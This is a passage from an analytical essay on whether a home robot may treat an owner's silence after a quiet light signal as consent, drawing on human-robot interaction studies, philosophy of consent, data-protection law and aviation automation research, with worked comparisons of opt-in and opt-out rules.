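A hallway study produced results more favourable to quiet signals. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) studied "legible" motion, which lets an observer quickly and confidently infer what a robot intends. Participants walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway, placing stickers at either end, while a robot repeatedly came towards them. One group of 45 did only this. Another 45 also listened to a recorded passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone.

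Both groups encountered three versions of the robot's software. One, called Social Momentum, exaggerated the robot's movement towards the side on which the robot and the person already seemed likely to pass each other. Another predicted which side the person would take and steered the robot visibly towards the other side. A third avoided collisions but was not designed to signal which way the robot would go.

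For each moment of an encounter, the researchers calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They treated the conflict as resolved once that predicted distance stayed above 0.8 metres. The table gives the average number of seconds from then until the closest approach, so a higher number means they resolved the conflict earlier.

| Robot's motion | Attentive participants | Distracted participants |
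|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
| Visible choice of the free side | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
| Collision avoidance only | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |

Legible motion helped distracted people as well as attentive ones. Distracted participants also changed speed less abruptly beside the Social Momentum robot than beside the one that only avoided collisions. Yet they rated the three robots about the same, which suggests the motion influenced them without their being very aware of it. Goyal and colleagues propose that distracted pedestrians rely more on simple movement cues at the edge of attention than on working out what the robot intends. Boos and colleagues mention a related finding that people may step round an obstacle and afterwards remember neither the obstacle nor avoiding it.

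Distraction probably didn't make people better at avoiding the robot. They walked more slowly when distracted, at 0.96 metres a second instead of 1.11, which gave them and the robot more time. The predicted distance also depends on both the person's path and the robot's, and the legible robots did slightly more of the avoiding, so part of the improvement may have come from the robot getting out of the way. Goyal and colleagues added the predicted distance in an exploratory analysis after their questionnaire item about the robot's intentions had shown no differences. However, the smoother walking independently supports the effect, and it would be wrong to conclude that busy people take in nothing from quiet signals.

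What people take in from such a signal may still be too little for judging a proposal. Goyal and colleagues use a model of how a pedestrian infers the robot's intention $g$ from its path $s$:

$$P(g \mid s) = \frac{e^{-C(s,g)/\lambda}}{\sum_{g'} e^{-C(s,g')/\lambda}}.$$

The cost $C(s,g)$ is higher when the path fits an intention less well, and the sum runs over all the intentions the robot might have. The parameter $\lambda$ represents inattention. As it grows, all intentions come to seem equally likely.

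In a hallway, a walker mainly has to distinguish two intentions, passing on the left and passing on the right, while the earlier kitchen table example had 32 possible proposals. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot's true intention fits its movement better than every alternative by a cost difference of $2\lambda$. With two possibilities, the observer gives the true one a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%. With 32, the probability is $e^2/(e^2+31)$, or about 19%. An observer who could pick the correct side of a hallway would therefore probably be wrong about the table, even when equally attentive and watching an equally distinctive movement. Goyal and colleagues did not estimate $\lambda$ for their participants, so real percentages could be quite different.

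A walker also gets constant feedback. If they misjudge the robot, they see the gap closing and change course, and the robot adjusts too. An owner who misjudges a pulse of light may not find out until the papers are gone.

The biggest difference is what the person has to decide. Someone walking past a robot only has to find a clear path, which people can do while thinking about something else and without being aware of it. An owner deciding whether a robot may throw out their papers has to remember what the papers are, consider whether anyone still needs them and form a view about the robot's plan, and that takes conscious thought. Movement at the edge of attention could therefore work well for showing where a robot is heading but still fail as a way of asking about somebody's belongings.

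### Signals over several days at home

All these experiments took place outside the home, and most participants spent about an hour or less with the robot. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) left a Temi robot with each of eight families for about four days. The robot drove to agreed places in the home, took a picture and, if the situation matched one the family had described in advance, spoke a reminder. For example, when it found two children doing homework together, it suggested that they work separately. Some reminders also appeared as a peripheral cue, a red dot on the robot's screen.

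The robot delivered 77 reminders. It spoke 49 of them after recognising a situation, and family members found the other 28 by checking the screen. Xu and colleagues do not report how many reminders the families missed or how many red dots nobody opened, so we can't calculate what share of the on-screen reminders people opened. Reminders also differ from proposals because they ask people to do something rather than announce what the robot will do. To measure missed proposals, researchers would need to log every proposal a robot made in a home and ask people soon afterwards whether they had noticed it and what they thought it meant, which none of these teams did.

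Families missed some of the robot's failures. It often gave no signal when it couldn't reach a place, and people found out only much later. In four homes, the robot failed to get back to its charger and its battery ran out unnoticed. These cases show that people can live alongside a robot for some time without checking whether it is working, but they aren't evidence that people overlook lights, because the robot gave no signal. Under the opt-out rule, this lack of checking would be a problem if the light failed, because a robot with a broken light looks the same as one with nothing to propose.

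A robot working in another room can't rely on a light on its own body. Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026), in *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, had 30 people ask for an object, such as a snack, which a robot then fetched from a separate room. In one condition, participants got no updates while they waited. In the other, a humanoid robot called Pepper stayed with them, announced each stage of the task and showed progress on a tablet. The updates raised the share of time participants spent facing something relevant to the task from 15.8% to 84.6%, and 83% of participants preferred having them.

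Updates can thus keep people informed about a robot they can't see, but these participants had asked for the object themselves and were waiting for it. If an owner on a call spent 85% of the time facing the robot's updates, the signal would hardly be peripheral. A busy owner might well ignore the updates, and then the 84.6% figure would no longer indicate how much they took in.

People may notice and understand a robot's signals differently after living with it for longer. Eight of Balci and colleagues' nine groups deliberately watched the partitions, partly because they were new, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that families start interacting less with a robot soon after it arrives. Short experiments may therefore overstate how closely people will watch a robot in the long run. Practice can also make signals easier to understand. In Balci and colleagues' face-to-face meetings,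 15 of 18 participants correctly understood that the opening partitions meant the meeting should end, partly because they had become used to the movement. After a few months, an owner might know what the soft light means but no longer notice when it comes on.

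## What consent requires and when silence can give it

Suppose the owner does notice the light, knows what the robot is proposing and keeps talking without answering it. According to the argument for the soft light, this silence counts as agreement. People often treat one another's silence that way, and sometimes they are right to. Whether a robot could be right to do so depends on what consent is and on what people must know before their silence can express it.

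Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act, and taking on an obligation not to interfere. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives the example that taking someone's mug wrongs them, but borrowing it with their permission doesn't. Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, notes that philosophers widely accept that valid consent must also be informed, voluntary and free of deception. So an owner who agrees to "tidying" without knowing that the robot may throw papers away has not validly consented to losing them.

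A robot presumably has no duties of its own, so strictly speaking, the owner's consent releases the people responsible for what the robot does.

### Kinds of consent

Consent to throwing away the papers could take several forms:

- *Express consent* is consent in words. The owner says "you can throw those away".
- *Implied consent* is consent that others infer from what a person does. The owner holds the papers out to the robot and nods at the bin.
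- *Tacit consent* is consent that a person gives by staying silent or inactive where others will understand this as agreement. The owner sees the proposal and deliberately lets it pass.
- *Hypothetical consent* is consent that a person would have given if asked. The owner has not actually agreed to anything.

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, brought distinctions like these into robotics research from the law of intentional torts, which covers civil wrongs such as battery, trespass and the unlawful taking or altering of someone's property. They call implied consent "inferred" and hypothetical consent "presumed". The law lets people rely on presumed consent when they push a child out of the way of a car, or tap a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. But they have to justify the act, for example by showing that it was minor and customary. Carrying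 off a dirty mug might pass that test, but throwing away someone's papers would not.

Sarathy and colleagues also describe *apparent consent*, where a person does not consent but someone else reasonably believes they do. In their example, a diner who has never been to an expensive restaurant finds it strange when the waiter folds their napkin. An opt-out robot whose owner missed the light has apparent consent at best, and only if it is reasonable to believe that silent owners agree. Even then, on their account, apparent consent permits the act but leaves it morally wrong, whereas actual consent removes the wrong.

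### Preference, acceptance and absence of complaint

A robot that learns a household's habits will often have better evidence of what its owner likes than of what its owner permits. Sarathy and colleagues warn against equating the two. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, distinguishes them with an imaginary device that reliably shows what people desire. If it showed that you wanted a friend to use your car, the friend would still need your permission, because you might decide against lending it. You might also lend the car for the sake of the friendship, without caring whether your friend drove it. So a robot that correctly predicts its owner would like a clear table still has no permission to clear it.

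People can accept something after it happens, as when an owner finds the papers gone, shrugs and carries on. But Renzo argues that nobody can give or revoke consent afterwards, because if they could, people would never be sure that they had acted permissibly. The owner can forgive the loss, but forgiving somebody implies that they did something wrong.

Someone who stays silent may have no complaint, or may be keeping one to themselves. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who says nothing while the driver takes an unusual route through a district that reminds the passenger of a past trauma. The driver might have a legal defence, but the passenger's consent is "absent and, at best, reluctant", and a considerate driver would respond to signs such as closed eyes. Similarly, an owner on the phone might let a robot carry on because objecting would mean interrupting the caller.

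### A state of mind or a communicated act

Philosophers disagree about whether consent must be communicated. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is just an attitude, which a person can have without expressing it. They were replying to Tom Dougherty, who argues that consent, like a promise, also requires communication. The law varies too. According to Sarathy and colleagues, consent in tort law generally depends on what the person is willing to allow, while in contract law it depends on outward behaviour.

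Bolinger explains why both positions are attractive. People exercise their own agency when they consent, which suggests that consent depends on what they decide. But consent also changes what other people may do. If somebody takes a mug without permission, bystanders have a reason to help the owner get it back, so they need to be able to observe whether the owner has consented. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent should ordinarily be enough to give it, even without an intention to consent.

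The two views differ on an owner who decided before the call that the papers could go, told nobody and then missed the light. If consent is an attitude, this owner has consented, and throwing away the papers does not violate the owner's rights. If consent requires communication, the owner has not consented, because continuing a phone call after missing a signal communicates nothing about the papers. The difference is smaller in practice because, as Bolinger reports, defenders of the attitude view add that people are still to blame if they take something without good reason to believe that its owner consents.

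Under most versions of the attitude view, an owner who never thought about the papers, but would have said yes if asked, has not consented. According to Bolinger, Alexander describes the attitude as deciding that one has no moral complaint about an action, and Hurd describes it as intending that the other person perform it. An owner who doesn't know about the proposal has done neither. Only a much less demanding version would count this owner as consenting. Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, uses one purely for illustration, in which people consent to anything they are not opposed to.

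Renzo discusses hypothetical consent through a case from the philosopher Mollie Gerver. A hurricane threatens the porch of a man who is abroad and can't be reached. His neighbour Katya infers that he would want her to enter his property and reinforce the porch. Renzo thinks she should do so, but that it would be a mistake to call this consensual. Katya relies on what people generally want for their porches, so she would do the same even if this man had decided, on a whim, to keep her out. Similarly, an opt-out robot whose owner missed the light will throw away the papers regardless of what the owner has privately decided. Katya's justification also doesn't apply to the robot, because the papers would be safe if it left them alone.

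Renzo's view combines elements of both sides. For full consent, one person must have waived a right and the other must be responding to signs of that decision. If there is only a waiver, the consent is "defective". Renzo imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car, and silently decides to allow it. The son has not violated his father's consent, but he may still owe him an apology or an explanation. The owner who had privately decided to let the papers go is like the father. The robot did what the owner had decided to allow, but only by luck, and somebody still owes the owner an explanation.

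Keiser argues that the attitude and the behaviour both matter because each guards against a different wrong. The first is doing what the person opposes, and the second is running an unjustified risk of doing so. Running that risk can be wrong even if no harm results, just as it is wrong to fire a gun into a crowd even if the shot misses everybody. On this view, an owner who turns out not to mind losing the papers may still have a grievance about the risk. Its seriousness depends on how likely the robot was to be wrong and how much was at stake, so the risk may be justified for a mug but not for papers the owner can't replace.

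### Simmons's conditions for tacit consent

Simmons does think that silence can be consent. In his example, a chairman tells a board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and that attendance is mandatory, and then asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks, so the members have all agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons regards this as consent in the full sense, differing from a spoken yes only in how the members express it. It must therefore be intentional and voluntary, like any other consent. He sets five conditions, which apply to the kitchen as follows:

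1. **Awareness.** It must be perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the silent person must know this. The owner has to notice the light and recognise it as a proposal to throw away the papers.
2. **A period for objecting.** There must be a definite period of reasonable length, and the person must know how to object. In the kitchen this is the *veto window*, the time between a proposal and the action in which the user can stop it. The owner has to know, for example, that a raised hand means no.
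3. **A clear end.** The person must know when it will be too late to object. A ring of light that shrank as time ran out would show this more precisely than the chairman's pause does.
4. **An easy way to object.** Simmons's example of a failure is a board whose members can object only by turning a perfect back handspring. Raising a hand is easy, provided that the robot doesn't mistake it for a gesture the owner makes while talking.
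5. **No severe penalty.** Silence means nothing if the chairman has objectors dismissed and imprisoned. Simmons does not count small costs, such as the fear of losing a lift to the station, so a brief interruption to most phone calls wouldn't invalidate the owner's silence.

The awareness condition fails if an owner misses the cue, or sees the light but takes it for a battery warning. Simmons assumes that no board member is asleep or "failed to hear". The condition of a clear end fails too, because an owner who doesn't know that the veto window has opened can't know when it will close. The condition of a period for objecting is partly met, since the owner may remember how to stop the robot without realising that now is the time to do it. Even if the remaining conditions hold, they don't make up for these failures.

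Silence after a soft light can therefore be consent. If the owner knows what the light means, sees it and chooses to let the veto window pass, all five conditions can hold. But silence would rarely be consent if owners notice the light only as often as the phone-game players noticed the robot waiter.

An easy way to object is valuable for its own sake. According to HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, a summary of research on what people want from robots, focus-group participants repeatedly said that it was important to be able to decline or override a robot's suggestions. But an owner who doesn't press a stop button within reach hasn't necessarily agreed to anything.

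Simmons developed his conditions partly in reply to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people tacitly consent to a government merely by owning land in its territory or travelling on its highways. Simmons objects that, on this view, these acts count as consent whatever the person intended. An opt-out robot makes a similar mistake if it takes an owner's staying on the phone as consent, since the owner would have continued the call anyway.

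Other philosophers require less. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, interprets Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person actually consents, which contrary evidence can overturn. In the kitchen, the presumption would be unreasonable if most owners who stayed silent had missed the light, and the evidence against it might come too late to save the papers. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, treats tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Cíbik proposes this definition for the legitimacy of governments, where citizens may have years to voice their dissent. It would suit an opt-out robot well, but the owner would have to object before the robot reached the table.

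### Responsibility for missing a signal

Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, challenges the requirement that consent be intentional. In Edward's version of the board meeting, one member is daydreaming when the chairman makes the announcement and asks for objections. The member's silence isn't meant as a sign of anything, but the others might reasonably say afterwards, "If you did not object, you consented." Edward suggests that silence can bind people who are responsible for giving the sign of consent, and the daydreamer is responsible because they weren't paying attention. If so, silence might sometimes count as consent even from someone who missed the proposal.

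The owner on the phone is harder to blame than the daydreaming board member, because board members attend meetings to hear proposals and respond to them, while people at home have no general duty to watch their robot. A peripheral cue makes the owner even harder to blame, since a designer can't consistently tell owners that they may ignore the light and then hold them responsible for ignoring it.

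Owners could accept that responsibility in advance. Edward imagines a contract under which anyone joining the board agrees that their silence will count as consent, whatever they intend at the time. Simmons also drops his conditions for people who confirm that they mean their silence as consent. A robot's owner might likewise agree during setup that it may go ahead with certain tasks if nobody objects. But if the owner later misses a light, the robot's authority to act comes from the earlier agreement, which is a form of standing permission.

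### Implicit consent in ordinary situations

Sarathy and colleagues argue that consent matters in everyday life as well as in medical procedures and other serious situations, and that people mostly give everyday consent implicitly. Restaurant customers, for example, rarely ask a waiter to take their plate. They put their knife and fork together, push the plate away or lean back as the waiter approaches. A robot waiter would have to read these cues, and also notice when a customer picks up a fork again to show that they are still eating.

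They distinguish cues by what they do to a permission, and each has a counterpart in the kitchen:

| Cue | Restaurant example | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| Grants consent | The customer pushes the plate away | The owner slides the mug towards the robot |
| Denies consent | The customer refuses with a gesture | The owner puts a hand on the papers |
| Withholds consent for now | "Not yet", when the waiter offers more wine | The owner holds up a finger to mean "after this call" |
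| Revokes consent | "No", after agreeing earlier | The owner says "stop" as the robot lifts the papers |
| Makes consent conditional | "Only if it is" a particular wine | The owner says "only the ones in the envelope" |

A robot that could recognise all of these would need an explicit yes far less often. However, in each case the person does something in response to the situation, and a person who has not noticed a robot's signal light is not responding to it.

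The surroundings can also provide cues. In one of their examples, a customer leaves a bar without quite finishing his drink, and the waiter reasonably takes away the mug. If the customer had left his bag on the seat, taking the mug might have been wrong, because the bag would have shown that he was coming back. In the kitchen, a pen lying on the papers could suggest that their owner is still working on them.

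Sarathy and colleagues don't want robots to seek consent for everything. A robot vacuum needs no permission to choose between random paths across the floor, and a care robot that sought approval for every movement would be a burden. They propose a research programme and do not test a robot that can read these cues. They also leave open whether a robot that can't tell if someone consents should ask or settle for apparent consent.

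### Why people at home seldom ask

These requirements may seem too strict for a home. People who live together borrow each other's mugs and chargers, usually without asking and without wronging anyone. Renzo notes that partners, siblings and friends can be good at telling when the other has agreed to something, such as lending a thing they aren't using, before either tries to communicate it. If a partner doesn't need a spoken yes, it may seem unfair to require a robot to get one.

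Part of the reply is that such households share norms more selective than "act unless someone objects". A partner who clears away mugs unasked would probably not throw out a pile of notes. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a hospital janitor who cleans a patient's room after a visit and throws out greeting cards along with the empty food containers. The janitor's role includes throwing out the containers, even though they belong to the patient, but not the cards, which are there to lift the patient's spirits. Even asking to throw the cards away might be inappropriate.

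A robot might eventually learn such norms, at least in the simpler cases. But once it had learned that it could always clear mugs in this household, it would be allowed to clear them whether or not it had pulsed its light first. So the comparison with family life supports letting robots do some things unasked, but not treating silence as agreement.

People who live together can also hold each other to account. If a partner throws away the wrong papers, the owner can demand an explanation, and the partner can apologise and help replace them. Keiser treats being able to legitimately blame someone and hold them accountable as a mark of having been wronged, and extends this to people whom someone has exposed to an unjustified risk. A robot can play an apology through its speaker, but it can't answer for its actions. That falls to the company that wrote the opt-out rule or whoever in the household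 switched it on, who may not have been in the kitchen or known about the papers. A shared home also raises the question of whose consent the robot needs.

### The rule on silence in data protection law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, people consent by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under its preamble, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent. The EU's Court of Justice took the same approach in a 2019 case about Planet49, a company that used a pre-ticked box in an online lottery to get people's agreement to cookies. The court reasoned that users who left the box ticked might not even have noticed it. An owner who says nothing after a robot pulses a light might not have noticed the signal either.

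The GDPR defines consent as agreement to the processing of personal data, so the rule does not extend to the movements of a robot's arm. If the robot's maker collects images of the owner in the kitchen, the regulation covers what the maker does with them. Carrying a mug to the dishwasher is not in itself processing of personal data, even if the robot uses those images to find the mug. Other law, including the torts that Sarathy and colleagues discuss, covers the unwanted handling of people's belongings.

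Even for data, the rule only defines consent. Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, so a company without it may be able to rely on another, such as needing the data to carry out a contract with the customer.

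## Acting unless stopped and acting only after a yes

Engineers had to choose between opt-in and opt-out rules long before anyone built household robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how this changes as a computer takes over more of the work. Their report is the origin of a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. Four of the levels in between, in the wording that later became usual, are relevant to a robot that makes proposals:

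- **Level 4:** the computer suggests an action and leaves the rest to the person.
- **Level 5:** the computer carries out the action if the person approves.
- **Level 6:** the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and then carries it out.
- **Level 7:** the computer acts first and then tells the person what it did.

Level 5 is the opt-in rule, and level 6 is the opt-out rule with a veto window. If the owner understood and answered every proposal, the robot would do the wanted jobs and skip the unwanted ones under either rule. The results differ only when nobody answers. For an owner who missed the pulse of light, a level 6 robot is no better than a level 7 robot. It may be worse, because a designer who assumes the owner saw the light may not make the robot report afterwards.

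### Consent and exception in the cockpit

Aviation researchers call these rules management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation can't act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it can start actions on its own, and the pilot has to intervene to stop them. *Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots. They strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. They moved towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

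It makes sense to want fewer requests about unimportant tasks, such as moving a mug at home. The effect of time pressure and workload is more worrying, because a busy pilot is also less likely to catch a mistake. Automation had surprised 78.2% of the pilots at some point. An owner on a call might likewise prefer a robot that doesn't wait for answers, just when they are least able to supervise it.

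Management by consent can also fail. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots who can refuse an action make informed decisions about it. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot had to detect. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, explain the two main types. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected way.

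The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they didn't stop the actions the machine proposed. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor system feedback and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation on the same problem, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation also contributed to missed conflicts. Pilots who trust the source of an instruction have less reason to check it. The effect of low trust in the automation is harder to explain, since one might expect distrustful pilots to watch it more closely.

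Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the descent, because their designers assumed that a new runway would usually require a new descent path. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to follow those restrictions. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check their instruments only for the changes they expect.

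An owner could make the same mistake with a robot that asks, "Shall I clear the table?" The owner says yes with the mug in mind, and the robot also throws away the papers. If the owner later checks that the mug is gone, everything will seem to be in order.

Unlike owners at home, these pilots were trained professionals whose job included watching the automation. But a flight computer is much harder to understand than a robot clearing a table, so owners wouldn't necessarily do worse than pilots. The experiment does show that requiring approval is not enough if people don't know what they are approving.

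### A worked comparison

How the two rules compare in a home depends on how many proposals the owner misses. Imagine a robot that makes 10 proposals a day. The owner has a 0.6 chance of noticing each one, a 0.8 chance of understanding it after noticing it, and a 0.9 chance of being able to answer in time after understanding it. These figures are only illustrative. The chance that a proposal gives the owner a real opportunity to refuse is

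$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.432,$$

or 43.2%. On an average day, the owner could refuse 4.32 of the proposals and would miss the other 5.68.

Suppose also that a tenth of the proposals are unwanted, and that the owner is as likely to miss these as the rest. Whenever the owner has a real opportunity to answer, they refuse unwanted proposals and, under the opt-in rule, say yes to wanted ones.

Under the opt-out rule, the robot takes 5.68 actions a day that the owner had no chance to refuse. About 0.57 of these are unwanted, or roughly four a week. The owner would have been happy with the others but didn't agree to them either.

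Under the opt-in rule, a missed proposal leads to no action, so none of those four unwanted actions happens. But the robot leaves about 5.1 wanted jobs undone every day, or 36 a week. That number would be higher if the owner sometimes saw a welcome proposal and didn't bother to answer.

The opt-in rule therefore gives up nine wanted jobs for each unwanted action it prevents. If effort is all that matters, this is worthwhile when an unwanted action costs the owner more than nine times what a wanted one saves. More generally, let $u$ be the share of proposals that are unwanted, $H$ the harm of an unwanted action and $B$ the benefit of a wanted one. The opt-in rule does better when

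$$\frac{H}{B} > \frac{1-u}{u}.$$

The share of missed proposals doesn't appear in this formula. A more noticeable light reduces the losses under both rules but doesn't change which rule is better for a given type of task.

The result varies widely between tasks. If removing a mug saves the owner 30 seconds, and fetching it back after a mistake takes a minute, the harm is only twice the benefit and the opt-out rule does better. If shelving the papers also saves 30 seconds, but finding them again takes ten minutes, the harm is 20 times the benefit and the opt-in rule does better. The ratio could be far higher for papers that the owner can't replace. Like the earlier measure $\Delta V - \Delta C$, this calculation leaves out permission, so an owner could reasonably want the opt-in rule for mugs as well.

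A robot can ask before acting without slowing the work down. In *ProVox*, Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that helps someone pack lunch bags. The user first tells the system what they want and teaches it some useful actions. While the user makes sandwiches, the robot suggests next steps with questions such as "Should I pack the Skittles next?" Participants finished 38.7% faster than with an earlier system that waited for instructions, and the burden on them was 31.9% lower.

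The earlier system also lacked the personal setup, so the questions may not account for the whole improvement. Because the comparison was with a robot that waited for instructions, it doesn't show how asking compares with acting unless stopped. Someone making sandwiches beside the robot is also much easier to ask than someone on the phone in another part of the kitchen.

### Longer waits and repeated signals

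A designer who wants to keep the opt-out rule could make the veto window longer. In the worked example, though, a longer window by itself improves only the last of the three chances. Even with unlimited time to answer, the owner would have a real opportunity to refuse only 48% of proposals ($0.6 \times 0.8$), up from 43.2%.

A longer window helps more if the signal stays visible. The robot could leave its light on until the call ends and give the owner another minute after that, though this would delay the mug as well as the papers.

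The robot could also repeat its signal. If the owner misses 56.8% of single signals, and each of three attempts has an independent chance of success, the owner misses all three only

$$0.568^3 \approx 0.183,$$

or about 18% of the time. Unwanted actions under the opt-out rule would fall from four a week to about 1.3. Under the opt-in rule, the number of wanted jobs left undone would fall from 5.1 a day to about 1.6.

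But the attempts are rarely independent. An owner who is asleep or out will miss all three, and one who mistakes the light for a low-battery warning will probably do so each time.

Suppose the owner is asleep or out for 30% of the proposals. To keep the overall chance of noticing a single signal at 0.6, the owner must notice about 86% of signals when at home and awake. If the attempts are otherwise independent, the owner still misses about 34% of proposals after three of them, nearly twice the earlier figure. The owner will miss at least 30% however often the robot repeats the signal.

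The robot could avoid many of these failures by pausing the veto window while nobody is home or awake. Checking whether anyone is home is much easier than checking whether someone on the phone has understood a light. Repeating signals would also make an owner who is present habituate to them sooner, because three signals for each of ten daily proposals add up to 30 a day.

### How quickly people stop a robot they are watching

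Even an owner who notices a mistake needs time to act on it. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) measured how long people took to stop a robot that was doing the wrong thing. The robot had two arms and a movable head with two eyes on a screen. Its head and eyes turned towards whatever it was attending to. In one version, each pupil also showed a reflection of that object.

The 33 participants asked the robot to put a spray can or a ketchup bottle on a red or white plate, and said "stop" if it made a mistake. They did three trials with each version of the eyes. In one the robot did as they asked, in one it picked up the wrong object, and in one it took the right object to the wrong plate. The researchers had programmed these mistakes and told participants nothing about the eyes. The table gives the average time before people said "stop".

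| Mistake | Plain eyes | Mirrored eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.52 s | 4.66 s |
| Wrong plate | 15.76 s | 14.58 s |
| Both combined | 10.32 s | 9.47 s |

The clock started when the robot's software began the action, so the times include the seconds before the robot gave any sign of its mistake. The mirrored eyes made people faster by a little under a second on average. A much larger gain was possible because the robot looked at the wrong plate well before its arm moved there, and a few participants with the mirrored eyes stopped it about ten seconds earlier than people did with the plain ones.

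Most participants seemed to notice when the mirrored eyes turned to the wrong plate, but they waited for the arm to move before saying "stop". Krüger and colleagues suggest that people could tell what the robot was looking at but not whether it was preparing to act or just scanning the table. They expect people to interrupt sooner with practice.

Most of these objections would have come too late if the veto window had closed when the arm began to move. For many people, the start of the movement shows most clearly what the robot proposes to do, so the window should stay open during at least the first part of the action. The kitchen robot could lift the papers and hold them over the table for a while, or carry them to the bin and wait there. After a late "stop", it would also need to put down whatever it was holding and stop moving, as the robot in the experiment did.

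These participants had an easier task than an owner on a call. The researchers had asked them to watch for mistakes, and they knew exactly what the robot should do because they had just given it the instruction. When a robot chooses its own task, the owner has no instruction to compare it with. The experiment therefore gives some idea of how fast people can object under good conditions, but not of how often a busy owner would object.

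### Acting on silence only after a glance

A compromise between the two rules would be to treat silence as a yes only if the robot has evidence that the owner saw the signal. The obvious evidence is gaze, which the robot can check with a camera. If the owner looks at the light during the veto window and doesn't object, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, it leaves the table alone.

In the worked example, the owner notices six of the ten daily proposals. If the camera identified those six perfectly, the three rules would compare as follows.

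| Rule | Actions a day without a real chance to refuse | Unwanted actions a week | Wanted jobs left undone a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 5.68 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Silence counts only after a glance | 1.68 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Opt-in | 0 | 0 | 5.1 |

The compromise prevents about 70% of the unwanted actions and gets more done than the opt-in rule. The remaining unwanted actions happen when an owner sees the light but doesn't understand it or can't answer in time, and a gaze-tracking camera can't identify those cases.

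Looking at information is weak evidence of understanding it. Olson cites a flight-simulator study in which pilots could detect an error only from one page of the flight computer. Nearly 25% of those who opened the page still missed the error, because the display was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. These pilots had deliberately opened the page, whereas an owner may glance towards the robot for no particular reason. A robot's light is simpler than a page of numbers, but it therefore explains less.

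Because of inattentional blindness, the owner may glance at the robot without even noticing the light. The camera could also mistake a look at the window behind the robot for a look at the robot. The table assumes that neither happens, so in practice a robot would act more than 1.68 times a day without giving the owner a real chance to refuse.

If Krüger and colleagues are right that most participants who watched the mirrored eyes noticed the wrong target early, these people knew the robot was about to make a mistake and intended to stop it if it did, but stayed silent while they waited to be sure. A robot that took a look followed by a few seconds of silence as agreement would have been wrong about them, even with a camera that worked perfectly.

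Gaze is more useful as a reason to hold back than as a reason to act. If the owner never looked towards the light, the robot has good evidence that they missed the proposal and that their silence was not a response to it. Even if the owner did look, their silence is only weak evidence of agreement. A designer could require stronger evidence, such as a look at the light and then at the papers, or a nod. But a nod is already a yes, so requiring better evidence eventually turns the rule into the opt-in rule.

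### When the robot gets a yes wrong

The opt-in rule protects the owner only if the robot recognises a yes correctly. An owner on the phone may say "yes, go ahead" to the caller just after the light has pulsed, or nod at something the caller said. If the robot mistook these for an answer to 5% of the missed proposals in the worked example, it would take about two actions a week without the owner's agreement. About one of these every five weeks would be unwanted, compared with four unwanted actions a week under the opt-out rule. The opt-in rule would still be much safer, but it would no longer guarantee that the robot acts only with consent.

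To reduce such errors, the robot could accept only responses that people seldom make by accident, such as a word addressed to it by name or a tap on its arm. These take a little more effort than a nod, so the robot might skip more jobs that people want done.

A robot can also hear the yes correctly and still do the wrong thing. The robot with the mirrored eyes picked up a bottle when participants had clearly asked for the purple can. The researchers caused that mistake by prompting its language model to misinterpret certain labels, but a robot could also misidentify an object by accident. It could then remove the owner's notes after the owner had agreed only to the removal of the old newspaper.

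In other cases the machine does exactly what somebody told it to do, but the person meant something else. Olson describes the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 flying to Cali, Colombia. Air traffic control had cleared the crew to fly directly to a point called Rozo. The crew entered "R" in the flight computer, but "R" stood for a different radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the opposite direction. The computer turned the aircraft almost right round while it was descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise they were off course, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

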